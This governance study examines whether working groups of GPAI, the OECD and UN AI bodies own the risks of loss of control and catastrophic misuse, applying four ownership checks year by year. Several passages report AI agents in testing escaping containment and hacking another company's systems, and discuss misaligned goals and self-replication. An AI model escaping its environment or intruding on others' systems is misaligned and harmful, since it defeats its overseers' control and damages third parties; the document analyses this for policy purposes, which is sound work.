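# Loss of control and catastrophic misuse in the working groups of international AI bodies

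## What the two risks are and what it means to own one

International bodies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) usually divide the subject among groups, each with its own theme, such as data governance, the future of work, or safe and trusted AI. There are now many such bodies. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 and joined in 2024 with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. A series of AI summits started at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and a network of government institutes that test advanced models followed a year later. The European Union has a code of practice for the makers of the most capable models. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue. Older bodies approach AI through their work on biological and chemical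 weapons.

The risk of people losing control of AI systems and the risk of people using them for mass harm do not fit neatly into working groups divided by theme. Both risks may lack an owner, meaning a group whose job is to deal with the risk, but this needs to be checked for each body.

### The two risks

Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's first thematic brief. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, says three conditions can lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to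 pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

This wording sets no minimum for how long the situation lasts or how much damage it does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control more strictly in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Their scenarios require AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that escapes its restrictions for a week before engineers shut it down could meet the panel's definition but would not meet the stricter one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in their sense. In September the panel found that all three of its conditions had occurred together in a real system. These statements differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because of seven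 months of progress. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which is probably more useful.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical or large-scale cyber attacks. Scams and faked intimate images are also misuse, but they don't cause harm on this scale. The biological risk became harder to dismiss in 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a later warning from an international group of experts that better performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs. It is less clear how much this raises the odds of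 an attack, because attackers still have to obtain materials and work with them, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much those barriers still hold people back.

In principle, intent distinguishes catastrophic misuse from loss of control, but the distinction is less clear in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios ranging from accidental to intentional, including people knowingly releasing a highly autonomous system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, groups dangerous AI capabilities, such as weapons development and cyber offence, in a single category. Those capabilities can lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failures. A working group that studies only malicious use or only malfunctions will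 therefore miss part of the problem.

Neither risk fits within just one of the usual themes. An agent that gets out of its test environment is an intrusion to a security specialist and a failure of testing to someone who writes standards. Researchers who work on data and training will want to know how the agent acquired its goal. The example also concerns labour, because the commercial appeal of agents lies in knowledge work done with little or no human oversight, as the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes. The report also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

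The theme a case is assigned to can depend on how people describe it. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Scientific Panel took the event as evidence about misalignment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that it showed a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law is the established remedy. Their reading would place the case with a working group on accountability or ethics, while the panel's would place it with one on safety research. The two readings are closer than the dispute suggests, because the panel also concluded that the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but a body that had to assign the case to one group would still have to choose.

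Misuse concerns just as wide a range of working groups. AI that predicts protein structures speeds up vaccine and drug development, so a science or health group has reason to promote tools that a security group would want to restrict. A data group would handle access to biological data. Once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), they cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, so the issue also involves whichever group handles innovation and open software. Ethics groups have long discussed research that can be used for both good and harm. Each of these groups could write something sensible about biological weapons without being responsible for the whole risk.

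### From a founding text to a government's desk

A mandate is the text that specifies what a body or group may and must work on. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) defines it as a request or directive for action, set out in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of an intergovernmental organ. These mandates belong to the member states, and UN staff carry them out. Outside the UN, the text may be a summit declaration, a law, or terms that a few founding governments agree on.

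Several steps separate that text from any work on a risk. The founders state a purpose, usually in broad terms. A secretariat or steering committee divides the purpose into themes and sets up a working group for each, a standing subgroup with its own experts and work plan. The group drafts a report, and officials above it decide whether to adopt it, take note of it or take no action on it. A risk can drop out at any of these steps. For example, somebody may turn "safe AI" into a list of projects early on, and nobody proposes a project on agents that escape control.

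GPAI went through all of these steps and had the most trouble with the last. Canada and France had wanted an AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel, as Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) recounts, and they placed the working groups under two centres, in Montreal and Paris. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that GPAI should supply practical tools and leave policymaking to officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission. A working group could therefore finish a report that no government had to consider. Brookings expected the merger with the OECD to fix this by giving the experts' work a direct channel into OECD recommendations through the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, which supports its Committee on Digital Policy.

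In the UN system, recommendations from an advisory or technical committee require action only after the General Assembly or the Economic and Social Council adopts them. Publishing a report also does not guarantee that many people will read it. Nearly 65 per cent of the more than 1,100 reports the UN Secretariat published in 2024 had fewer than 2,000 downloads each. The United Nations cautions that downloads alone do not prove or disprove a report's usefulness.

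### Four checks

A group owns a risk if it is responsible for that risk by name, has to report on it, produces work on it and has a decision-maker to send that work to. Each of these four conditions is a check with three possible answers.

| Check | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mandate name the risk? | The text names the risk or describes it unmistakably | The text names only a wider category, such as "safety" or "security" | The text is silent or rules the risk out |
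| Must a standing group report on it? | A permanent group has a duty to report on the risk | A group may take the risk up, or a temporary project covers it | No group has the task |
| Has work on it appeared? | At least one report, test or guideline deals mainly with the risk | The risk gets a passage, a chapter or a database entry | Nothing has appeared |
| Does a decision-maker receive the work? | A named body that can adopt rules, spend money or order action must consider it | Governments receive the work but need not respond | The work goes to the public at large |

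A group within a body owns a risk only when all four answers are yes for that group. If a summit declaration names loss of control, one institute studies it and a committee elsewhere could act on it, there is a good deal of activity, but no group is obliged to deal with the risk. A group can also own a risk and handle it badly.

"Partly" is the answer that requires the most judgement. The word "safety" in a mandate can cover faulty medical software as well as an agent that copies itself to outside servers. If a group with that mandate publishes a good study of such agents, the third answer becomes "yes", but the first stays at "partly" because the next chair could drop the subject without breaching any instruction. Databases are similarly hard to classify. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in its AI incidents monitor, with an AI-generated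 summary and a notice that the monitor does not represent the OECD's official views. Such an entry records the event but does not commit any group to studying it, so it counts as "partly" on the third check and does not count towards the others.

### Two test cases

Broad mandates are easier to judge against a particular event, and two imagined ones cover most of the ground.

In the escape case, an AI agent breaks out of one company's test environment and into the systems of another company abroad. The OpenAI incident is its nearest real counterpart. No person planned the attack. The victim's government has little power over the developer, and the developer's government may not hear of the damage. An international body is clearly useful here because no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on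 AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* points out.

In the weapon case, a model gives a non-state group substantial help towards a biological weapon, meaning help it could not readily have found in a textbook or through a search engine. This time there is a culprit, and long-standing treaties forbid the weapon. The difficulty is that weapons experts and AI model experts mostly work in different organisations.

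In both cases, tracing the event through a given body means asking whether news of it would reach the body, which group, if any, would have to take it up, and whether the findings would go to somebody with the power to act or only be posted on a website.

### Many bodies and nobody above them

There can be a gap even with so many bodies at work. Political scientists call such a group a regime complex. In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Raustiala (2018) define this as an array of partially overlapping institutions that has no hierarchy among them and includes more than one international agreement or authority. They emphasize the lack of hierarchy. Within a country, a court, a parliament or an election can settle which of two agencies is in charge, but there is no agreed way to settle this between international bodies.

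International bodies can overlap and still let some goals "fall through the cracks", as Alter and Raustiala put it, because each body sets its boundaries for its own reasons. Their members and staff also differ. Alter and Raustiala give the example of an institution with an economic mandate, economists on its staff and regular dealings with industry, which will tend to reach different decisions from an environmental institution even if the same states belong to both. Several bodies may therefore take up a popular subject while all leaving out the same awkward issues, which no one has the authority to assign to any of them.

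The OpenAI incident had both features. The OECD's monitor logged it, and the UN's panel wrote a brief about it. But Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report incidents under the EU's AI Act probably did not cover it, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

Whether a regime complex is bad is a separate dispute. Alter and Raustiala list benefits, including room to experiment and the chance of progress where states cannot agree on one comprehensive treaty. Brookings applies the idea to AI and judges a network of bodies stronger, more agile and harder to capture than a single institution, though somewhat incoherent. Advocates of centralised governance weigh that trade-off differently. The favourable view concerns the network as a whole, which can be agile even when nobody is assigned to a given risk.

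### Why a risk might have no owner

Where the checks do turn up a gap, at least four explanations compete, and they leave different traces.

A risk may lack an owner because the working groups' themes cut across it. In that case, parts of the risk should appear in the output of several groups, with no group required to put them together and no record that anyone proposed an owner and was refused. If bodies that divide their work by risk have owners and bodies that divide it by theme do not, that would also suggest the division is the likely cause. Breadth alone explains little, because data and labour also run through all of AI policy and GPAI gave each of them a working group.

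States may have left the risk out on purpose. Alter and Raustiala observe that governments sometimes prefer the ambiguity of a regime complex, and that political leaders can take credit for belonging to an institution and later blame it for failing. The best evidence of intent is an express exclusion, like the one that limits the Scientific Panel to the non-military domain. A government's stated objection or wording that negotiators struck from a draft would also count, but a final text that simply doesn't mention the risk doesn't show whether states omitted it deliberately.

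A third possibility is that the mandate is old. In November 2023, governments at Bletchley signed a declaration that recognised risks from misuse and from problems of control in frontier AI, so a mandate from before then may omit them only because of its date. Old mandates also tend to remain unchanged. The United Nations found that more than 85 per cent of its active mandates have no instructions on review or termination, and that since 2010 more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have closely repeated earlier texts. The Assembly has begun to address this. On 31 March 2026 it voted by 168 to 4 for a resolution on how it creates, carries out and reviews mandates, according to Global Issues' *UN80* (2026). If age is the cause, the risk should appear once governments revise the text. If they wrote or renewed a mandate in 2024 or later and it still omits the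 risk, the omission needs another explanation.

Finally, a body may sensibly leave out a risk that another body already covers. For example, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping subjects such as bias and copyright that the previous edition had covered, partly to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's. The documents should show this kind of deferral, and the other body should pass the four checks. If it fails them, the risk still has no owner, even though the first body had a reason to leave it out.

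More than one of these can be true of the same body. Its founders may have overlooked a risk in 2020, and their successors may later have found the omission convenient. In that case, the best guide to when the omission became deliberate is the dates of the texts and the record of what governments said when they reopened them.

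## The Global Partnership on AI and its four working groups, 2020 to 2024

GPAI's founders divided its work into four themes: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Because none of these is a risk, GPAI is a good first case for testing whether loss of control and catastrophic misuse go unassigned when a body divides its work by theme.

### From a climate panel to applied projects

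The idea came from Canada during its 2018 presidency of the G7, and France took it up during its own presidency in 2019. The two governments planned a counterpart to the UN's climate panel, called the International Panel on AI. Every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. According to Brookings, the US joined in 2020 partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the "panel" became a "partnership". The administration also wanted the OECD to host GPAI and wanted GPAI to be based on the OECD's 2019 AI principles. GPAI opened in June 2020 with 15 members and had 29 by 2024.

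The body's purpose changed along with its name. In 2019 France had expected it to propose guidelines for the development of AI, but the governments that preferred practical tools won that argument. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the version of its mandate that ministers approved in Tokyo that November, GPAI would concentrate on applying AI and putting the OECD principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". The members also ruled out any work on national defence.

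Part of the first plan survived, because the members still gave GPAI the task of assessing information about AI on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a phrase that comes almost word for word from the climate panel's principles. But GPAI ran projects, so it covered a risk only if somebody proposed a project on it and somebody else agreed to pay. This made neglected risks easier to leave out than in an assessment panel, which has to cover its whole field and whose readers would notice an empty chapter.

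Each GPAI working group proposed projects once a year. A Steering Committee of six government representatives and six experts turned the proposals into a work plan, and an Executive Council of all the member governments approved it. Finished reports went to ministers, who had to welcome and discuss them but did not have to act on them. The Executive Council could also create or close working groups if the Steering Committee proposed it, so the rules allowed governments to add a fifth group on safety.

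### Four mandates and one principle

The Montreal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported the other two, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The responsible AI group had the broadest mandate. Its experts were to contribute to the "responsible development, use and governance of human-centred AI systems", according to the OECD's archived page *Working Group on Responsible AI*. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* states that the data governance group was to "provide expertise on data governance" and promote handling data in line with human rights, innovation and social benefit.

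The two Paris groups had narrower mandates. According to the OECD's *The Future of Work*, the first group was to analyse "how the deployment of AI can affect workers and working environments", with attention to training. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*, the innovation group was to find ways to "drive international collaboration on AI R&D and innovation" and to move research results into industry, especially small firms.

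None of these mandates mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse, but all four groups worked under a principle that covered both in general terms. It is one of the OECD principles reproduced in an annex to the terms of reference, under the heading "Robustness, security and safety". It requires AI systems to work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". An agent that attacks another company's servers fails that standard. So does a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, if its developer could have foreseen the misuse.

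The members never assigned this principle to a group. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts prepared for the Tokyo summit in November 2022, each group explained how it understood its task, and the groups used "safety" to mean different things. The data governance group wanted a safe and secure environment for data, while the future of work group meant health and safety at the workplace. The responsible AI group came closest to covering the principle, but addressed only about a third of it. Its list of qualities that audits of AI systems should measure included robustness and reliability, alongside fairness, transparency and sustainability, but left out safety and security.

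The working groups did include people who knew the subject. The responsible AI group's 64 experts included Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was a member of the group on the future of work.

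### The projects, year by year

The 2022 report describes 13 projects. The responsible AI group had four, on climate and biodiversity, social media, pandemic modelling, and drug discovery. The data governance group had three, on privacy-protecting technologies, trusts that hold data for a community, and "data justice". The future of work group was collecting case studies from workplaces, writing principles for fair work, and building an online laboratory where workers could try out AI. The innovation group worked on small firms, intellectual property, and small farms.

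None of the 13 projects concerned loss of control or catastrophic misuse, so GPAI never had to decide which group such a project belonged to. The 2023 plan had no such projects either. The experts wrote that it included nine continuing and eight new projects, but they listed 18. PwC, a consultancy working for Japan's economy ministry, counted the 2024 projects by group, and its counts add up to 19.

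| Group | 2022 projects | 2023 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Data governance | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Future of work | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Innovation and commercialisation | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Across groups | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Of which on loss of control or catastrophic misuse | 0 | 0 | 1, in part |

A few of the early projects covered topics close to loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The social media project studied whether recommendation systems push users towards terrorist and violent extremist content, not what AI might enable an attacker to do. The innovation group built an index for rating companies that sell AI to small businesses. The index measured "end-to-end control of AI", but this meant whether a supplier manages its product well.

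The passage in the 2022 report that comes closest to these risks is about foundation models, the large general systems on which chatbots run. GPAI's experts called these models opaque and "weakly controllable", and warned of what they could do "in the wrong hands". They had misinformation campaigns and criminal fraud in mind, which fall well short of mass harm. Still, they had identified both weak control and malicious users as problems shortly before ChatGPT made such models famous.

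The experts' response shows how a risk can drop out between a theme and a project. They made the social implications of foundation models a priority shared by all the groups. They concluded that governance had to become more agile, and that the first project in response would be on regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where regulators and companies try out new technology. In the 2023 plan this became a prototype sandbox for a "procurement scenario", and the description did not mention weak control or AI falling into the wrong hands.

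The responsible AI group went further in July 2023, with a paper whose title calls for detection mechanisms as a condition of releasing the most advanced foundation models to the public. Such a demand on the developers of the most capable systems is unusual for GPAI. Detection helps people recognise what a model has produced, but it doesn't keep an agent inside its test environment or stop a model from giving dangerous advice.

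### The pandemic subgroup

GPAI did have a subgroup whose subject overlapped with biological risk. It created the subgroup, on AI and pandemic response, in July 2020 as Covid-19 spread, and merged it and its projects into the responsible AI group in February 2022, according to the OECD. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work on the future of work*, an early post by co-chairs Harayama and Bauer, already described the subgroup as part of the responsible AI group before the merger.

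Its stated purpose was to support responsible "AI-enabled solutions to COVID-19 and other future pandemics", which treats AI only as a help. So does the pandemic resilience project that the responsible AI working group ran afterwards. The project's experts catalogued promising tools against Covid-19, started working with five modelling teams on the effects of measures other than drugs and vaccines, and combined several models to forecast how an epidemic spreads and what it costs. GPAI's titles and project descriptions from 2022 to 2024 give no sign that anyone asked whether AI could help cause a pandemic.

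The omission is most striking in the drug discovery project. Its experts argued that AI could make new medicines faster and cheaper to find, and that this would work best with open science and shared data. They had good reasons, since the market does not reward companies for developing antibiotics that the world needs. But a biosecurity specialist would want to examine that openness. The 2022 project description discusses incentives, funding and partners, and does not mention misuse. Such a specialist in the group might have raised it, but the group's mandate did not make that anyone's job.

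The pandemic work on forecasting and drug development could also have reduced the damage from a deliberate attack, but it had no bearing on whether a model gives attackers substantial help.

### SAFE, the project that did name both risks

The best evidence against a gap at GPAI is a project called Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE). In October 2023 the G7 leaders, who had begun a joint process on generative AI at Hiroshima that year, called for project-based cooperation with GPAI and the OECD. In December GPAI added SAFE to its 2024 work plan. NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts GPAI's third centre, in Tokyo, reports in *SAFE Project* that about 400 experts were invited to take part and the organisers chose 18. They worked in three tracks: the technical safety of large language models, the governance of their data, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning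 AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

The third track produced a database of risks and countermeasures. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) sorts the risks into malicious use, wider social harms and misalignment. Malicious use includes AI-assisted bioterrorism and advanced cyber attacks, and misalignment includes self-replication and potential loss of control. The paper defines loss of control as scenarios in which humans can no longer govern or direct what AI systems do, which is close to the definition the UN's Scientific Panel adopted in 2026. The database held about 80 articles. Each article on a risk explains what drives it and links to possible countermeasures, so readers can see which risks have none.

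GPAI's experts divided their own safety classification by risk and included both loss of control and misuse. A later version of the catalogue, run from a school of government in Dubai, has eight headings, including loss of control and malicious or criminal use. The OECD's *AI safety solutions mapping* explains that the loss of control heading covers systems that monitor AI for unusual behaviour and isolate it automatically.

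SAFE's other report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), is less relevant. It surveys how AI safety institutes and companies test their models, and it recommends containment and shutdown mechanisms for high-risk systems. But its chapter on the misuse of generative AI is mostly about misinformation, deepfakes, bias and the risks of AI agents.

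SAFE's planners wanted to identify safety measures, assess how well they work, and present them to member countries. Hodes and Corruble say their mapping mainly catalogues the measures and does not comprehensively evaluate their effectiveness, so the second step remained largely undone. The work finished at the end of 2024, and NICT (2025) announced the following September that the two reports had been published. Both reports carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members had not approved them. The published mapping report still has a placeholder where the database's address should be.

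SAFE also depended on its two leaders, Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes, and on outside money. Martinez and Hodes had argued for it since late 2023, and both appear on the innovation group's list of participants. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the mapping. SAFE belonged to none of the four groups because its designers meant it to work across all of them. The OECD now files SAFE's reports, including the one on AGI, under data governance.

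### The four checks

The answers are the same for loss of control and for catastrophic misuse.

| | Mandate names the risk | Must report on it | Work has appeared | Decision-maker receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Data governance | No | No | No | Partly |
| Future of work | No | No | No | Partly |
| Innovation and commercialisation | No | No | No | Partly |
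| SAFE, 2024 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Responsible AI gets "partly" on the first check because of robustness, and on the second because it could have chosen to take up either risk. The last column describes how every group's reports reached ministers, though the four groups had nothing on these risks to send. SAFE's row is the hardest to judge. Its third answer could be "yes" if the mapping counts as a report mainly about severe risks. Even then, SAFE was a temporary project, and no government had to respond to it.

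If the escape case had happened in 2023, news of it might have reached GPAI informally through the experts who worked at AI companies, but no group would have had to look into it. The responsible AI group could have proposed a study in the next yearly round, and if the Executive Council had approved it, ministers would have received a report perhaps a year later. In the weapon case, the pandemic modellers could have helped forecast the outbreak, but nobody would have had to find out what the model had told the attackers. A government that wanted to keep GPAI out could also have argued that the matter was one of national defence.

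### Why the groups left these risks out

The age of the mandate explains part of this. Governments chose the four themes in 2020 and revised the terms of reference a year before the Bletchley summit. In 2022 the experts described their task as understanding the impacts of AI and encouraging its responsible development, but in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023) they wrote of "advanced AI systems" and of "safe, responsible and ethical deployment". SAFE came in the next work plan, as one would expect if the omission was mostly a matter of timing.

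But the adjustment was small. PwC counted six new projects for 2024, of which four were about the future of work and one was SAFE. Ministers approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) in New Delhi six weeks after Bletchley. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *GPAI Summit 2023*, the risks they acknowledged included disinformation, unemployment, unfairness and threats to intellectual property, personal data and human rights. The list doesn't mention loss of control or mass harm. The summary is weak evidence, since it comes from an Indian exam-coaching company and may be incomplete, but it doesn't suggest that ministers had changed their minds about what GPAI was for.

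GPAI's preference for practical tools over policy only partly explains what it left out. The preference would have kept GPAI from recommending a treaty or a licensing scheme, but it did not rule out practical tools such as a test of whether agents stay within their limits or a guide to screening models for dangerous biological knowledge. SAFE itself came about through the G7 leaders' call for practical work on generative AI. The exclusion of national defence could better explain a deliberate omission, since it might have discouraged work on weapons, but it has no obvious bearing on an accident at a private company.

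The way GPAI selected projects probably mattered more. Its terms of reference required projects to follow the members' priorities, which its experts listed in 2022 as climate and biodiversity, pandemics and global health, and human rights. The experts also explained which of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals each of the 13 projects served. Drug discovery and fair work fit these goals easily, but anyone proposing a project on agents that escape their test environments would have started at a disadvantage, even if no government objected.

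Against the charge that themes create gaps, the OECD page says that the responsible AI group, like all of GPAI's groups, "does not operate in a silo". This was largely true. Data governance experts advised on the climate, social media and drug discovery projects, and the two Montreal groups ran a joint project on the transparency of algorithms in government. Climate change cuts across the four themes as much as loss of control does, yet GPAI worked on it for years. Division by theme therefore cannot fully explain why GPAI took so long to work on the two severe risks. Governments asked for the climate work, and some paid for it. The two severe risks had no such backing until the G7 leaders made their call in October 2023, and GPAI then adopted a project within two months. In July 2024, before SAFE's experts had held their first meeting, GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI.

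## The OECD's expert groups and the merger of 2024

The OECD brought six expert groups into the merger. Five of them covered risk and accountability, incidents, data and privacy, computing and climate, and an index for measuring trustworthy AI. The sixth, the Expert Group on AI Futures, came closer to dealing with both loss of control and catastrophic misuse than any of GPAI's four groups had.

### A network of advisers

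All six groups belonged to a network of volunteer experts that an OECD committee agreed to create in July 2019 and has renewed every year since. The OECD describes the groups as advisory in the network's terms of reference. They are not official OECD bodies and cannot make decisions or issue guidance on its behalf. The OECD asks members for at least two and a half hours a month. Groups aim for full agreement but can settle for a "rough consensus" of more than half. If they can't reach that, the secretariat may describe the disagreement in its reports.

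The OECD expert groups' advice had a clearer route to governments than GPAI's. In early 2022 the committee now called the Digital Policy Committee turned its expert group on national AI policies into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. The remaining groups could feed their advice into the OECD's work programme through the working party, which answered to the committee. The committee answered to a council of ambassadors. But the arrangement did not require anyone to ask the groups about any particular risk.

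Most of the groups also had little reason to raise loss of control or catastrophic misuse themselves. The OECD sums up the subject of risk and accountability as "AI has risks and all actors must be accountable", which covers both biased hiring tools and biological weapons. The incidents group existed to help governments track harm and near misses. The computing group studied how much computing capacity countries have and its environmental effects.

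### AI Futures and its ten risks

AI Futures grew out of an interest in extreme risks, although the OECD works mainly on economic policy. Before the group existed, the OECD's AI and foresight units invited a few leading AI technologists to a closed workshop on possible future developments, held under an initiative on "Emerging Global Existential Risks" (OECD, 2023).

The group first met on 13 July 2023 and had 54 members from at least 21 countries. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Yoshua Bengio and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also belonged to GPAI's responsible AI group, attended the first meeting, as did employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The OECD called the group unique because few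 other international efforts looked at the future of the technology. This was fair at the time, four months before the Bletchley summit, but soon became outdated.

In the group's founding note, the OECD (2023) reported that many experts were concerned about keeping increasingly general AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and about preventing the misuse of advanced systems. The group was also to consider AGI, and the OECD reported experts' view that governments should reduce its risks well before anyone builds it. This is much closer to the two severe risks than anything in GPAI's mandates, but it meets the first check only "partly", because alignment and misuse are broader categories than loss of control and mass harm.

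The group began with a survey in August 2023, in which the OECD asked members to rate 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions). Members scored each item from 0 to 10 on how important it was for governments to focus on it, and again on how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it. The OECD's foresight staff then sketched good and bad futures from the items in both the top fifth for importance and the top half for what the OECD (2024) called "actionability".

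This method could drop a risk that experts considered grave but hard to reduce. Some members asked the OECD to make clear that a low score for actionability did not mean low priority. The list of bad futures included frequent misuse of AI by malicious actors. It did not name loss of control, although it did include a lack of governance for high-risk models and a lack of technical tools for safe AI. The OECD left the individual scores out of its summary because responses were still coming in, so the summary doesn't show whether the filter removed loss of control or members rated it lower.

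By June 2024 the group had reduced its list to 38 risks, and it chose ten of these for its main report. The OECD published the report on 14 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *International*, a notice in the trade press. The abstract of the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* describes ten priorities of each kind. A post on the OECD's website, the OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, sets them out in this order:

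| | Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster science | Sophisticated cyber threats | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| 4 | Help with climate change and other global problems | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
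| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Restraint of competitive races |
| 6 | Better information | Incidents in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| 7 | Better health care and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparation of workers |
| 8 | Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
| 9 | More capable citizens and civil society | Opacity and weak accountability | Prevention of concentrated power |
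| 10 | More open institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at particular benefits |

Cyber attack is the only form of catastrophic misuse with its own entry among the ten risks, and the post's examples range from phishing to finding weaknesses in energy grids. Biological and chemical weapons have no entry. The post mentions AI that predicts protein structures, but only as a benefit, the same pattern as in GPAI's drug discovery project.

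Loss of control comes under misaligned objectives. The post illustrates misalignment with software that screens job applications and learns to repeat past discrimination, and says the consequences could be catastrophic as systems become more autonomous. The category would therefore cover an agent that escapes from its developer as well as a great deal of ordinary bias. The policy priorities are more specific and include research on alignment and on ways to evaluate capabilities that could lead to dangerous uses. All ten are actions for governments, and none would put a particular international group in charge of a risk.

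Loss of control came up by name at the group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, when Rossi presented ideas for its second year. One idea was to examine subjects on which members disagreed, such as "loss of control" scenarios. According to the OECD (2024), several members wanted a separate workstream on AGI that would cover the risk of people struggling to keep control. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, and one said that large technology companies often drove the discussion to attract funding. The co-chairs and the secretariat also proposed reserving formal OECD publications for subjects on which members largely agreed and using blog posts or working papers for exploratory ones. Under that proposal, a subject chosen because experts disagreed about it was unlikely to appear in a formal publication.

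Members agreed on two other limits that matter more in hindsight. The group should avoid duplicating others' work, which members expected to become harder as more countries set up AI safety institutes. It should also leave present and very near-term matters to other OECD groups. Under that rule, AI Futures could address loss of control only while it remained hypothetical. If an agent had escaped, the incidents group would have handled it.

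### A merger about hosting

The day after that meeting, GPAI's Executive Council approved the merger. The immediate reason was administrative. According to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), the OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year negotiating a new agreement but did not conclude one, so they extended the old one by six months, to 30 June 2024.

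A working group that began with 18 member governments met five times between January and May 2024 to decide what should follow. It offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could join the OECD's AI work in a new body under the GPAI name. On 7 March the Executive Council chose the second option. It approved the final text on 26 June, four days before the hosting arrangement was due to end, and gave ministers two days to comment, after which silence would count as consent. GPAI and the OECD announced the integrated partnership in New Delhi at the start of July.

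The members had set four priorities for the design: keeping GPAI's identity and brand, including more countries, making the body serve its members, and working closely with experts on varied kinds of output. None concerned which subjects the new body should cover. Members also saved money. Those that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would start with a yearly fee of 20,000 euros, down from the 54,000 euros that members had been paying towards GPAI's secretariat.

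The partnership has three governing bodies. A Council of ministers gives general direction and endorses results. The main body is the Plenary, in which every member government has a seat. It meets at least twice a year, approves the programme and budget, admits members, and decides which papers to publish. A smaller Steering Group, which also includes the experts' co-chairs and representatives of business, unions and civil society, prepares proposals but does not make decisions. Below these bodies, an expert community combines the advisers of GPAI and the OECD.

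The secretariat works with the experts to outline each paper in the official programme, and takes the outline first to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary. It then writes the full text and returns to the Plenary for approval. This improves on GPAI's old procedure. Experts can also run projects outside the programme under a related brand. Members have three weeks to comment on these projects, which receive no money from the partnership's budget. GPAI's SAFE project had relied on a similar arrangement.

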